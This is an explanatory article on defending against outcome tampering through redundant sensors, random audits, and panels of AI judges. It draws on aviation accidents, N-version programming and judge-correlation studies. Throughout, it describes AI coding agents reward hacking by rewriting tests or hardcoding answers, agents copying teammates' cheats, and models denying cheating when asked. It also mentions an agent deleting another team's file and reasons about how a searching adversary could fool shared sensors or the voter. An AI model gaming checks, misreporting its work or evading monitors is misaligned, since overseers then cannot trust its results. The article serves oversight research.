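# Redundant sensors and random audits as defenses against outcome tampering

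## How outcomes are measured, faked and checked

Developers train coding models, AI systems that write software, by giving them programming tasks and rewarding the attempts that pass a set of automated tests. Each test runs the new program on some input and compares the result with the right answer. If the model can edit the test files, it can earn the reward either by writing a program that works or by rewriting the tests so that any program passes. Rewriting the tests is an example of *outcome tampering*, which means making the measurements of an outcome look good without bringing the outcome about.

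People and firms faked outcomes long before AI systems could. A carmaker can build an engine that runs clean only while an inspector measures the exhaust, and a road contractor can bill a village for gravel that never arrives. Engineers, regulators and auditors have mostly relied on two defenses. They measure the same outcome in several ways, or they pick a few cases at random and find out, at some expense, what happened.

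### Outcomes, sensors and ground truth

The *outcome* is whatever the person setting the task wants to happen. For the coding model, it is a program that behaves correctly on every input. A *sensor* is anything that reports on the outcome, such as a thermometer, a bank statement, a unit test (a test of one small piece of a program), or an AI judge (a language model that grades another model's work). *Ground truth* is what actually happened, as far as the best available check can establish it. For a program, that check might be an experienced engineer reading the code for an hour, which no developer can afford for every attempt in a training run.

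People use sensors when checking the outcome directly is difficult or impossible. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples: developers check whether a function passes some test cases when they want it to behave correctly always, and website owners measure the time users spend on a page when they want to know whether the users are satisfied. The paper calls it "measurement tampering" when an AI system subverts several such measurements to give the appearance of success. When every measurement comes out positive, the paper calls the case a real positive if the outcome occurred and a *fake positive* if it did not, a difference that a developer who looks only at the measurements cannot see.

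In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and a scoring rule called the reward function gives each attempt a number. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters so that the kinds of attempt that scored well become more frequent. Because the algorithm uses only the score, it reinforces rewriting a test so that it passes just as it reinforces writing a correct program.

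AI researchers call the result *reward hacking*, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. One form is rewriting the tests. Another is hardcoding, where the model writes a program that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected answers. Hardcoding leaves the test files untouched, but the program is just as useless on new inputs.

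### The case for several sensors

Using several sensors to measure one outcome, called *redundancy*, can make tampering much less likely to succeed. Suppose a tamperer can fool each of three sensors with probability 0.1. If the sensors are independent, meaning that fooling one makes fooling the others no more likely, the tamperer fools all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. A developer who adds two mediocre sensors to the first, and accepts work only when all three report success, therefore cuts the rate of fake positives a hundredfold. In about 27% of attempts, the tamperer fools one or two sensors but not all three, and the disagreement gives the developer a reason to look closer.

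Suppose that in 5% of cases a single trick fools all three sensors, and in the other 95% the sensors remain independent. For the coding model, the trick might be to change the program that runs the tests and prints their results, since every test depends on it. The tamperer then succeeds with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.051, which is roughly fifty times the 0.001 for sensors that are always independent. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one cause makes several sensors wrong together.

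Adding sensors cannot bring the probability of failure below the probability of a trick that fools them all. A fourth sensor of the same quality, vulnerable to the same trick, lowers the probability of failure only from 0.051 to 0.050, while halving how often the trick occurs lowers it to 0.026. A developer with a limited budget is therefore often better off removing a weakness the existing sensors share than buying another sensor, provided someone has identified that weakness. Researchers can measure how strongly sensors' errors are correlated, and have done so for panels of AI judges.

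Requiring approval from every sensor also increases the share of good work that is rejected. If each of three sensors independently rejects good work 5% of the time, about 14% of good work will fail to get approval from all three.

Coding models already face sets of sensors like this. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used a public collection of programming problems to build a test environment where an agent could easily hardcode the answers or edit the test files. It checked for cheating with held-out tests that the agent never saw, AI judges, and a detector for edits to the test files, and compared the results with human review. The AI judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases. An additional sensor is useful to the extent that it catches cheating the others miss, and the held-out tests improved detection only a little.

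The 5% figure is also based on the assumption that the trick turns up by chance, but training is closer to a search. If the agent stumbles on the trick once and collects the reward, the training algorithm makes the trick more frequent, so a weakness that affected one attempt in twenty can come to affect most of them. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening to monitors, automated checkers that flag cheating so that the developer can penalize it. A monitor that is useful early in training may miss most of the cheating later, because the penalties have removed the kinds it could detect and left the rest. An error rate measured before training is therefore a poor guide to the error rate afterwards.

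### The case for random audits

An *audit* checks a single case against ground truth, and the *audit probability* is the chance that a given case is audited. AI training uses the same arrangement with a *weak verifier*, which needs few resources and checks every output, and a *strong verifier*, which is more reliable but needs more resources and checks only a few. Infrequent audits can still change behavior if the penalty for being caught is large enough.

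*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) gave this idea its standard form. In the model, a person commits an offense if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in some other activity. If *Y* is the income from the offense, *p* the probability of conviction and *f* the punishment expressed in money, the expected utility is *p* × U(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × U(*Y*), where U is the value the person places on an amount of money. For someone indifferent to risk, U is the amount itself, so the expected utility is *Y* − *pf* and depends on the probability and the punishment only through their product.

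Under the *deterrence condition*, an agent expects to lose by tampering when the audit probability times the sanction exceeds the gain from tampering. The *sanction* is everything the agent loses when an audit catches it, including the reward it would otherwise have kept. If the gain is 10 and a caught agent forfeits only that gain, the sanction is also 10, and the developer has to audit every case to make tampering break even. If a caught agent loses 200 in total, tampering breaks even when the developer audits 5% of cases (10/200), and the agent expects to lose at any higher audit rate. These figures assume that an audit always detects tampering. If audits detect it only half the time, the 5% becomes 10%.

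An agent's gain from tampering depends on what it could have earned by honest work. Suppose the agent could earn the same reward of 10 honestly, but with effort that offsets 3 of it. Tampering then gains the agent only 3, so the prospect of forfeiting the 10 if caught deters it at any audit probability above 30%. An agent that cannot do the task at all gains the full 10 by faking the result. Forfeiture alone therefore works fairly well for easy tasks and badly for hard ones, whose results are also the hardest for the developer to check.

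Since audits cost money and large sanctions may not, the cheapest way to meet the condition seems to be very few audits with very large sanctions. Becker concluded that when offenders are indifferent to risk, society loses least by lowering the probability of conviction toward zero and raising the punishment to match. But judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high, and an agent can lose only what it has. Becker also noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. Early estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States suggested the same. Becker showed that, within the model, this is true only for offenders who like risk. Against such offenders, halving the audits and doubling the sanction leaves the product of the two unchanged but produces more offenses.

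Becker denied that the theory assumed perfect knowledge or very fast calculation, and a model under reinforcement learning need not calculate whether tampering is worthwhile. Training favors whatever earns more reward on average, so if audits and penalties bring the average reward for tampering below that for honest work, training will tend to favor honest work. But the audits must include some tampered attempts during training, because a penalty that the model never incurs cannot change its parameters.

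### Catching, deterring and estimating

People use audits to catch tampering, to estimate how often it happens and to deter it, and a program that does one of these well can do another badly. Suppose 40 of 1,000 finished tasks involve tampering, and a developer audits 50 of the 1,000 at random. On average, the audits catch two of the 40. That leaves 38 fake positives in use, so the audits are nearly worthless for catching cases. They still give a reasonable estimate of how often tampering happens, since two in 50 is 4%, the true rate, although a sample that small could also have contained none or five. Whether the audits deter the next agent depends on what that agent expects and on what happened to the two that the developer caught, not on the number caught or the estimated rate.

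Catching tampering, deterring it and estimating how often it happens call for different audit designs. Auditing the most suspicious cases catches more tampering than auditing at random, but the rate found in those cases doesn't estimate the rate across all cases. Audits deter tampering only if agents know, or have learned from experience, that audits occur. Estimating the overall rate requires choosing cases at random, and if agents expect audits, the estimate describes their behavior under that expectation. They may behave worse when they don't expect audits.

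Recent experiments with AI agents show that catching a cheat may not deter others from copying it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, built on six frontier models, that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was marked as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had thrown it out. The record shows agents that the cheat was caught, but it also shows them how to carry it out. In Becker's terms, the rejection may have given the agents little information about the sanction they would face themselves.

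### How often current models cheat

The most recent broad comparison comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company launched in December 2026. Its reward hacking benchmark covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results, gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

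"Cheating" here covers more than outcome tampering. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that it includes crossing boundaries the agent should have respected, as when an agent freed up disk space by deleting a large file another team was still using.

Cheating rates vary between tests, even for models from the same developers. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models a set of hacking exercises in July 2026. Each model tried to cheat in between 7.8% and 14.1% of its runs, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). Constantin (2026) wrote in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the models would not admit it when asked. In Vaid's experiments, when agents were told that any work that passed the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round,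 before they had seen anyone else do so.

Some of this spread comes from how the instructions are worded. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's Astra that a chess game would test its ability, and in 20 of 20 games the model used a chess program available on the machine without disclosing it. Once the instructions defined "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, it did so in none of five games. Five games is a small sample, but the drop is large enough to suggest that some measured cheating comes from different interpretations of the rules.

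The rates are also measurements, so they depend on how reward hacking is detected. Efroni points out that researchers usually rely on human inspection or AI judges, either of which can be unreliable. He proposes planting known loopholes in the tasks so that a program can record when an agent uses one. This gives something close to ground truth for the planted loopholes, but not for loopholes nobody thought of.

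### What to ask about a set of checks

The two calculations above depend on a few facts that differ between sets of checks, and answering four questions establishes most of them.

1. What did the sensors share? Anything in common, such as a power supply, a supplier, a body of training data or a mistaken assumption, can put a floor under the rate of fake positives.
2. Who controlled the sensors? An agent that installs, pays for or can edit a sensor may not need a clever trick to fool it.
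3. Could the agent foresee the audit? If it can tell which cases will be audited, it can behave well in those and tamper in the rest, where the audit probability is effectively zero.
4. What did being caught cost? With a small sanction, even frequent audits leave tampering profitable.

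## Aircraft sensors and program versions that failed together

Airliners carry several copies of their important instruments, and nobody on board has a reason to fake the readings. Airliner accidents therefore show how redundancy can fail without any tampering. Software engineers have tried the same defense by having different people write the same program separately.

### Flight 888T

On 27 November 2008 an Airbus A320 operated by the charter airline XL Airways Germany crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, in southern France, killing all seven people aboard. France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, led the inquiry. According to its *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, the flight was meant to check the aircraft's systems before the airline returned it to its owner, Air New Zealand.

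The A320 has three angle-of-attack sensors, each with a small vane on the outside of the fuselage that lines up with the oncoming air. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets that air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The A320's flight computers normally keep the angle below that point even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back.

Three days before the flight, maintenance workers rinsed dust off the newly painted fuselage without covering the sensors. *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011) describes a test from the BEA's investigation in which a high-pressure jet forced a little water into a sensor's casing, enough to block the sensor once the water froze. Heaters warm the vanes in flight but not the inside of the casings, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. About twenty minutes after takeoff, at 32,000 feet, the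 water in two of the three sensors froze. One vane stuck at 4.2 degrees and the other at 3.8, both ordinary angles for cruising. *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (Albright, 2016) reproduces the BEA's finding that the monitoring system gave no warning because the two vanes had stuck at almost the same moment and at almost the same angle.

The crew's list included a check of the stall protection, which required slowing the aircraft until the computers activated it. Airbus's test crews do this at 14,000 feet. The XL Airways pilots, who had no training for such flights, improvised the check at about 4,000 feet on the approach to Perpignan.

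The pilots' speed display marked the speeds at which the protection should act. Because the computers calculated these speeds from the frozen angle readings, the marks were too low and fell in proportion as the aircraft slowed. The crew waited while the speed fell from 136 to 99 knots in 35 seconds. Then the one working sensor triggered the stall warning.

The captain applied full thrust and tried to push the nose down, the standard response. But by then the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, fully nose-up. The control system soon switched to a mode in which the pilots had to move it back by hand, and nobody did. The nose rose past 50 degrees, the speed dropped below 40 knots, and the recordings end 62 seconds after the first warning.

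The crew had missed an earlier message on a cockpit screen to check the aircraft's weight. The message appeared because two computers' estimates of the weight disagreed. One computer estimated it from the angle of attack, while the other subtracted the fuel burned from the takeoff weight. Comparing these two different kinds of measurement had exposed an error that comparing three similar sensors had not.

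The frozen sensors alone would probably not have caused a crash. A few minutes earlier, the captain had suggested postponing or skipping the low-speed check, and if the crew had done either, the aircraft could have landed normally. Instead, they relied on the protection to keep them safe while they tested whether it worked.

### Majority voting

In majority voting, several units measure or calculate the same thing and the system acts on the answer most of them give. Two units are enough to reveal a fault, but not to tell which one is wrong. The avionics engineer Peter Lemme explains on Satcom Guru (2019) that designers add a third to break the tie.

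Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU (2015), set out the procedure used on the A321, a longer version of the A320:

1. The flight control computer receives an angle of attack from each of the three sensors and calculates the mean.
2. It compares each angle with the mean.
3. If one angle differs from the mean by more than a set threshold, the computer rejects the unit that supplied it.
4. As long as it has not rejected sensor 1 or sensor 2, it uses only those two in its further calculations.

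Suppose sensors 1 and 2 have frozen at 4 degrees and sensor 3 correctly reads 13. The mean is 7, so the frozen sensors are 3 degrees away from it and the working sensor is 6 degrees away. Whenever two readings match, the third is twice as far from the mean, and the computer rejects it first whether it is right or wrong. On Flight 888T, the computer rejected the correct angle and kept the two frozen ones.

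Trusting the majority makes sense if sensors fail independently. Suppose each sensor has a 0.001 probability of failing on a given flight, and failed sensors give the same reading. When two sensors disagree with a third, either the third has failed alone, with a probability of about one in a thousand, or the other two have both failed, with a probability of about one in a million. The odds that the majority is right are about a thousand to one. But if a shared cause, such as a careless rinse, makes those two fail together once in ten thousand flights, the odds drop to about ten to one.

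The BFU described the procedure because the same thing had happened again in November 2014, when two vanes froze on an A321 climbing out of Bilbao with 109 people on board. The angle that triggers the protection decreases as an aircraft flies faster, and this time it fell below the frozen readings. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the computers pushed the nose down as if the aircraft were close to stalling, and it descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute.

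The computers then rejected the working sensor, and a fault message identified it. The crew switched off the unit connected to that sensor, saw no change, and switched it on again. For almost an hour, one of the pilots had to hold the stick more than halfway back to keep the aircraft level. Technicians on the ground then compared the three angles and suspected the two sensors whose readings matched. When the crew switched off the unit connected to one of those sensors, the protection shut down and the aircraft flew normally again.

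Sensors can also fail from the same cause without giving the same wrong reading. Australia's transport safety bureau, the ATSB, investigated a flight on which blocked drain holes trapped water in the probes that measure airspeed. All three systems gave wrong speeds, but at various times during the takeoff and climb. The aircraft's computers detected the errors, disconnected the autopilot and alerted the crew.

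### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Hardware often fails because parts wear out, and two copies of a part rarely wear out at the same moment. Programs fail because of mistakes in their design, which every copy contains. *N-version programming* is meant to avoid these shared mistakes by having separate programmers write *N* versions from one specification and letting the versions vote. Researchers first proposed it in 1978, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Its promised gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

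Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran every version on one million further inputs and compared its 241 yes-or-no results per input with those of a reference program. They counted a version as failing on an input if any of its results was wrong.

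Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But 1,255 inputs caused at least two versions to fail together, and two of those inputs caused eight to fail.

To find out how many such coincidences independence would produce, the researchers started from each version's own failure rate. If version *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ, the probability that none fails on a given input, *P*₀, is the product of all the terms (1 − *p*ᵢ). A similar calculation gives *P*₁, the probability that exactly one fails. The probability that two or more fail is then *P* = 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁, which comes to about 126 inputs in a million. The test statistic was

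*z* = (*K* − *nP*) / √(*nP*(1 − *P*)),

where *K* is the observed number of coincidences and *n* the number of inputs. It measures how many standard deviations separate the observed number from the expected one. A value above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, and the experiment gave about 100.

The programmers had made some of the same mistakes without copying each other. For example, some compared two angles by comparing their cosines, which is valid in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers.

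Even when programmers work separately, their versions can also fail together without containing the same mistake, if some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each version fails on a random 10% of those, and no version fails on anything else. Each version then fails on one input in a thousand. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together on one input in a million, but here they do so on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in ten thousand.

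Supporters of N-version programming objected that the students had worked informally and tested too little, and that a stricter process would have removed many of the shared faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that critics had misdescribed their work, which examined only whether versions fail independently. They had also limited their conclusion to the program they studied. The objection gives good reason not to expect the same number of coincident failures elsewhere. But stricter testing makes failures rarer without making the remaining ones independent, and those may occur mostly on the hardest inputs.

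In the experiment, adding a second version helped a great deal, though far less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. The published counts imply that an average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million and that an average pair failed together on about 13. With independent failures, an average pair would have failed together on about 0.4 inputs in a million.

Testing cannot establish that program versions fail independently in systems that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that no experiment could justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for it were too weak. If two versions fail together once in a billion hours, an engineer running one pair would wait about 114,000 years, on average, to see a joint failure.

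N-version programming also cost about *N* times as much as writing a single version. The Shape of Code reports that people are experimenting with it again now that language models can write programs cheaply. Versions written by one model may share more mistakes than the students' versions did, a problem that also affects panels of AI judges.

### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers often describe common-cause failures with a single number, beta (β). In the beta-factor model, each unit fails with probability *p*. A share β of those failures comes from causes that disable every unit at once, and the rest affect each unit separately. Two units both fail with probability

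β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

With *p* at 0.001 and β at zero, two units fail together once in a million. With β at 10%, they fail together about once in ten thousand, because the first term is 0.0001 and the second is less than a hundredth of that. The average pair of programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment corresponds to a β of roughly 2%.

In this model, if an engineer makes each unit ten times as reliable, independent pairs fail together a hundred times less often. With β at 10%, pairs fail together only about ten times less often, because the common-cause term shrinks in proportion to *p* rather than *p*².

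Engineers estimate β from records of past failures, which include few common-cause failures because these are rare. The model is also crude because it assumes that a common cause disables every unit. On Flight 888T, ice blocked only two of the three sensors, which was worse for the vote than if all three had given different answers. More detailed models assign separate failure probabilities to pairs and larger groups of units.

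### Removing what the units share

Engineers lower β by making redundant units less alike. Each kind of difference removes only some shared causes of failure, as the frozen sensors on Flight 888T illustrate.

| Difference between units | Shared causes it removes | Relevance to Flight 888T |
|---|---|---|
| Physical principle | Conditions that upset one way of measuring | An estimate of weight from fuel burned exposed the error |
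| Supplier | Design and manufacturing flaws in one model | Another model might have kept the water out |
| Location | Local damage, such as a bird strike | The frozen sensors were on opposite sides of the fuselage, and the rinse reached both |
| Power supply and electronics | Electrical and computer faults | The sensors fed separate air data systems, which did not protect them from water |

After the 2014 incident, European regulators ordered airlines to replace certain older sensors, which seemed more vulnerable to bad weather than the newest ones from Thales. Replacing a weak model makes shared failures rarer even if all the sensors on an aircraft are still the same model, but a flaw in the new model could make them all fail together.

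Lemme argues for testing each sensor independently of the others. His examples are the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor set off a chain of false warnings and automatic commands. He writes on Satcom Guru that a large constant error like the one in the first crash would have been detectable during the takeoff roll. He adds that a third sensor without such tests could make the system more complex and less available.

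Airbus may since have adopted a test of this kind. An anonymous pilot replying to Rocket3837 (2023) in the pilots' forum thread *A320 AOA* wrote that newer software compares each vane's angle-of-attack reading with the load factor, the ratio of the wings' lift to the aircraft's weight. A vane that stays still while the lift changes would fail that comparison, even if another vane had frozen at the same angle.

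### When someone looks for the shared weakness

An agent that searches, as a model in training does, can easily find even a shared weakness that rarely causes an accident. Suppose one in every 10,000 actions open to the agent makes two sensors wrongly report success. After 10,000 random attempts, the agent has a 63% chance of having found such an action, and after 50,000, more than 99%. If the sensors were independent and one action in a million had this effect, 10,000 attempts would give it only a 1% chance. Making sensors less alike therefore still helps against an adversary, mainly by lengthening the search.

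An adversary who knows the voting rule can also pick two sensors and make them give the same false reading. Accidental errors don't always match. The vanes on Flight 888T happened to freeze within half a degree of each other, but the wrong airspeeds in the Australian case differed enough for the computers to detect.

The best remedies may also change. Separate locations and power supplies protect against fires and electrical faults, but do much less against an agent that can reach every location. Nuclear inspectors face this problem when they install paired surveillance devices in plants that other people run. If the sensors work on different physical principles, the agent has to fool each one in a different way, unless it can alter the voter, the single component that every reading passes through.

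## Panels of AI judges that share their errors

Developers often use AI judges or *reward models* to grade summaries, explanations and other open-ended work. Reward models learn from people's choices between pairs of answers and can then score any answer. AI judges and reward models are sensors of answer quality, and both make mistakes.

Researchers have therefore tried combining the scores or votes of several judges, often from different companies. But judges built separately can still make the same mistakes, as the 27 student programs did.

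### How many independent judges a panel contains

Suppose *J* judges each score an answer, and each score differs from the answer's true quality by an error that averages zero and has variance σ². The developer uses the average of the scores. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the judges' variances and covariances, divided by *J*². There are *J* variances of σ² each and *J*(*J* − 1) covariances, which average *r*σ², where *r* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The variance of the average is therefore

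(*J*σ² + *J*(*J* − 1)*r*σ²) / *J*² = σ²(1 + (*J* − 1)*r*) / *J*.

With *N* independent judges, it would be σ²/*N*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges, meaning the number of independent judges whose average would be just as accurate:

*N* = *J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)*r*).

*N* equals the number of judges when *r* is zero and falls to one when *r* is one. For values in between, *N* approaches 1/*r* as the panel grows. Common causes impose a similar limit in the beta-factor model.

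| Judges on the panel | Effective number at *r* = 0.20 | Effective number at *r* = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| Ceiling (1/*r*) | 5.0 | 2.3 |

The effective number describes the accuracy of the average, but it doesn't determine how often every judge is wrong at once. For example, three judges might each approve 10% of bad answers, with any two of them both approving 4%, which is a correlation of 0.33. If the 4% consists of the same answers for every pair, all three judges approve 4% of bad answers. If each pair shares a different 4%, no bad answer gets three approvals, but 12% get two. The second panel is therefore better for a developer who requires unanimous approval, but worse for one who goes by majority vote.

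### Nine judges that counted as two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured these correlations for nine models from seven families: two from OpenAI, two from Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

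The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. On two similar collections of sentences, they were equivalent to 2.35 and 2.48 independent judges. On RewardBench, a test in which judges pick the better of two responses, the correlation was 0.44, making them equivalent to 1.99.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. If the judges had made the same kinds of errors independently, the majority vote would have been right on about 94%. On the other three tests, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

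All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and 9.1% of those unanimous labels were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

Judges can fail together just because some cases are hard, as program versions can. To test this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among pairs that had divided people to a similar degree. This kept the effect of difficulty but removed any other link between the judges, and the average correlation dropped to 0.06. The test would miss pairs that are hard for language models but don't divide people. The majority label is also debatable for some ambiguous sentences, so judges who agree with each other against it may not be wrong. This matters less on RewardBench, which has fixed right answers and where the correlation was higher.

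Using different companies' models helped little. Pairs of judges from the same company had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from two companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the remaining seven counted as 1.93 independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, except for one unstable method that recovered more on one test but did worse than a simple majority vote on another.

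People seem to share fewer errors than AI judges do. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, although the estimate treats them as interchangeable.

None of the nine models is a current frontier model. Newer judges probably make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes are not necessarily less correlated. The panel was far more accurate on RewardBench (93%) than on the sentence pairs, yet its effective number was lower on RewardBench.

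### Errors that disagreement can't reveal

Developers sometimes treat disagreement among judges as a warning and send the disputed answers to a person. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show which errors this can find. In the simplest version of their analysis, judge *j*'s error on an answer is *c* + *u*ⱼ. The *shared error*, *c*, is the same for every judge, and the *judge-specific error*, *u*ⱼ, is independent from judge to judge. The variance of the panel's average error is

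Var(*c*) + Var(*u*)/*J*.

Averaging shrinks the judge-specific part and leaves the shared part untouched. Disagreement, measured as the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, has an expected value of

((*J* − 1)/*J*) × Var(*u*),

which doesn't contain *c* at all. Take nine judges with Var(*u*) = 0.56. If they have no shared error, the variance of their average error is 0.06. If Var(*c*) is 0.44, it is 0.50, about eight times as large, yet the judges disagree exactly as much as before.

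The error that the judges share can't be measured from the scores alone. Suppose every judge gives long answers one point more than short ones. Long answers may be one point better, or they may be no better and every judge may overrate them. The scores are the same in both cases. Afrin and Shihab's proof generalizes this example. It adds a quantity *h* to the true quality of each answer and subtracts it from every judge's error, where *h* can be any quantity that varies from answer to answer and averages zero. Each score is the sum of quality and error, so the scores stay the same even though the shared error has changed. Measuring the shared error therefore requires information from outside the panel or an assumption about how the errors arise.

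### Picking the best of many answers

A developer might generate *K* answers to a question and keep the one with the highest average score from the panel. This favors good answers, but also answers that the panel overrates.

Afrin and Shihab put a limit on the damage. They assume that large errors in the panel's average are no more likely than under a bell curve with variance *v*. The probability that the panel overrates a given answer by more than *t* is then at most exp(−*t*²/2*v*), and the probability that it overrates at least one of *K* answers by that much is at most *K* times as large. This product falls to one when *t* reaches √(2*v* log *K*), where log is the natural logarithm, and shrinks rapidly beyond that point. A more careful version of the argument proves that, on average, the panel overrates the winning answer by no more than

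√(2*v* log *K*),

plus any constant amount by which it overrates every answer to the question. The winner's true quality falls short of the best available answer's by at most twice that square root, on average.

The limit grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of answers, so going from 32 answers to 1,024 raises it by only 41%. A panel lowers the limit by reducing *v*. With nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.44, *v* is about half what it is for one judge, so the panel's limit at about 1,000 answers equals the single judge's limit at 32. Nine independent judges would not reach that limit until the search covered about 35 trillion answers. Even a panel with strongly correlated errors can therefore make a search for overrated answers considerably longer, though by far less than the number of judges suggests.

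The result also covers searches in which earlier scores guide the choice of later answers, as long as the errors stay within the same limits at every step. Reinforcement learning can violate that condition, and Afrin and Shihab exclude such training from their guarantee.

### Why two outside anchors help

An *anchor* is a measurement of quality from outside the panel. Subtracting the anchor's score from a judge's score gives an estimate of the judge's error, but the anchor has errors too. If the anchor underrates an answer, every judge seems to have overrated it, so noise in a single anchor looks exactly like an error that all the judges share.

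A second anchor can remove this illusion. Suppose the judges' shared error on an answer is *c* and the two anchors' errors are *a* and *b*. Measured against the anchors, the shared error appears to be *c* − *a* and *c* − *b*. Multiplying the two gives

*c*² − *cb* − *ac* + *ab*.

If all three errors are independent and average zero, the last three terms average to zero over many answers, leaving the variance of *c*. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations, the method's estimates stayed within 0.002 of 0.625, the true variance of the panel's average error, however noisy the anchors were.

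The anchors should work in different ways because the method fails if their errors are correlated. If both anchors are language models that underrate the same answers, *ab* no longer averages zero, and the method counts the anchors' shared error as the panel's. If the anchors overrate the same answers as the panel, subtracting their scores hides the shared error. Afrin and Shihab recommend, for example, combining an exact check of the final answer with a judge that isn't on the panel.

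Developers most need judges for open-ended work, most of which can't be checked exactly. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as anchors. The models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on grade-school math problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions, where they tended to rank answers in opposite orders.

### Tests with real reward models

Afrin and Shihab also tested panels on answers from two small language models, picking the best of 32 answers to each of 200 questions. A panel of four reward models from three families counted as about 1.5 independent judges. The panel overrated the winning answers by 33% less than a single judge did for one language model and 46% less for the other, but the quality lost by not picking the best answer fell by only 10% and 16%. These figures were all measured against a single anchor, a reward model from a fourth family, so some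 of the error the judges appear to share may be the anchor's own.

A second test used math problems with known answers, so the judges' choices could be checked exactly. The researchers tried all 31 panels they could form from five reward models. The full panel overrated its chosen answers less than single judges did, and it chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often. None of five other ways of combining the scores found correct answers reliably more often than the plain average did.

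At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 44 of the 120 test problems, but the panel still picked a correct one for only 12. The model that wrote the answers solved only about 3% of problems per attempt, so stronger models might give different results.

Afrin and Shihab then tried to turn the theory into a guarantee for this task. They estimated the panel's error from 80 pairs of answers, and the resulting limit was so loose that it ruled nothing out. They calculated that a useful estimate would take about 100,000 pairs. The guarantee has to hold for any errors that fit the declared range of scores, including rare large ones, and a small sample provides little information about those.

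### Training against a panel

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google had found the same mixture of benefits and limits three years earlier in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, which determines a model's initial parameters and the sample of text it learns from. For each task, they then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds to make 25 reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar kinds of answers. But when two reward models from different initial training runs ranked 16 new answers, they usually ranked different ones first.

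Panels of separately pretrained reward models worked better than panels whose members shared their initial training and differed only in fine-tuning. Both worked better than a single reward model. Still, all members of a panel shared some errors, and training amplified them. Summaries became too short when rewarded for factual accuracy and too long when rewarded for overall quality. Assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answers.

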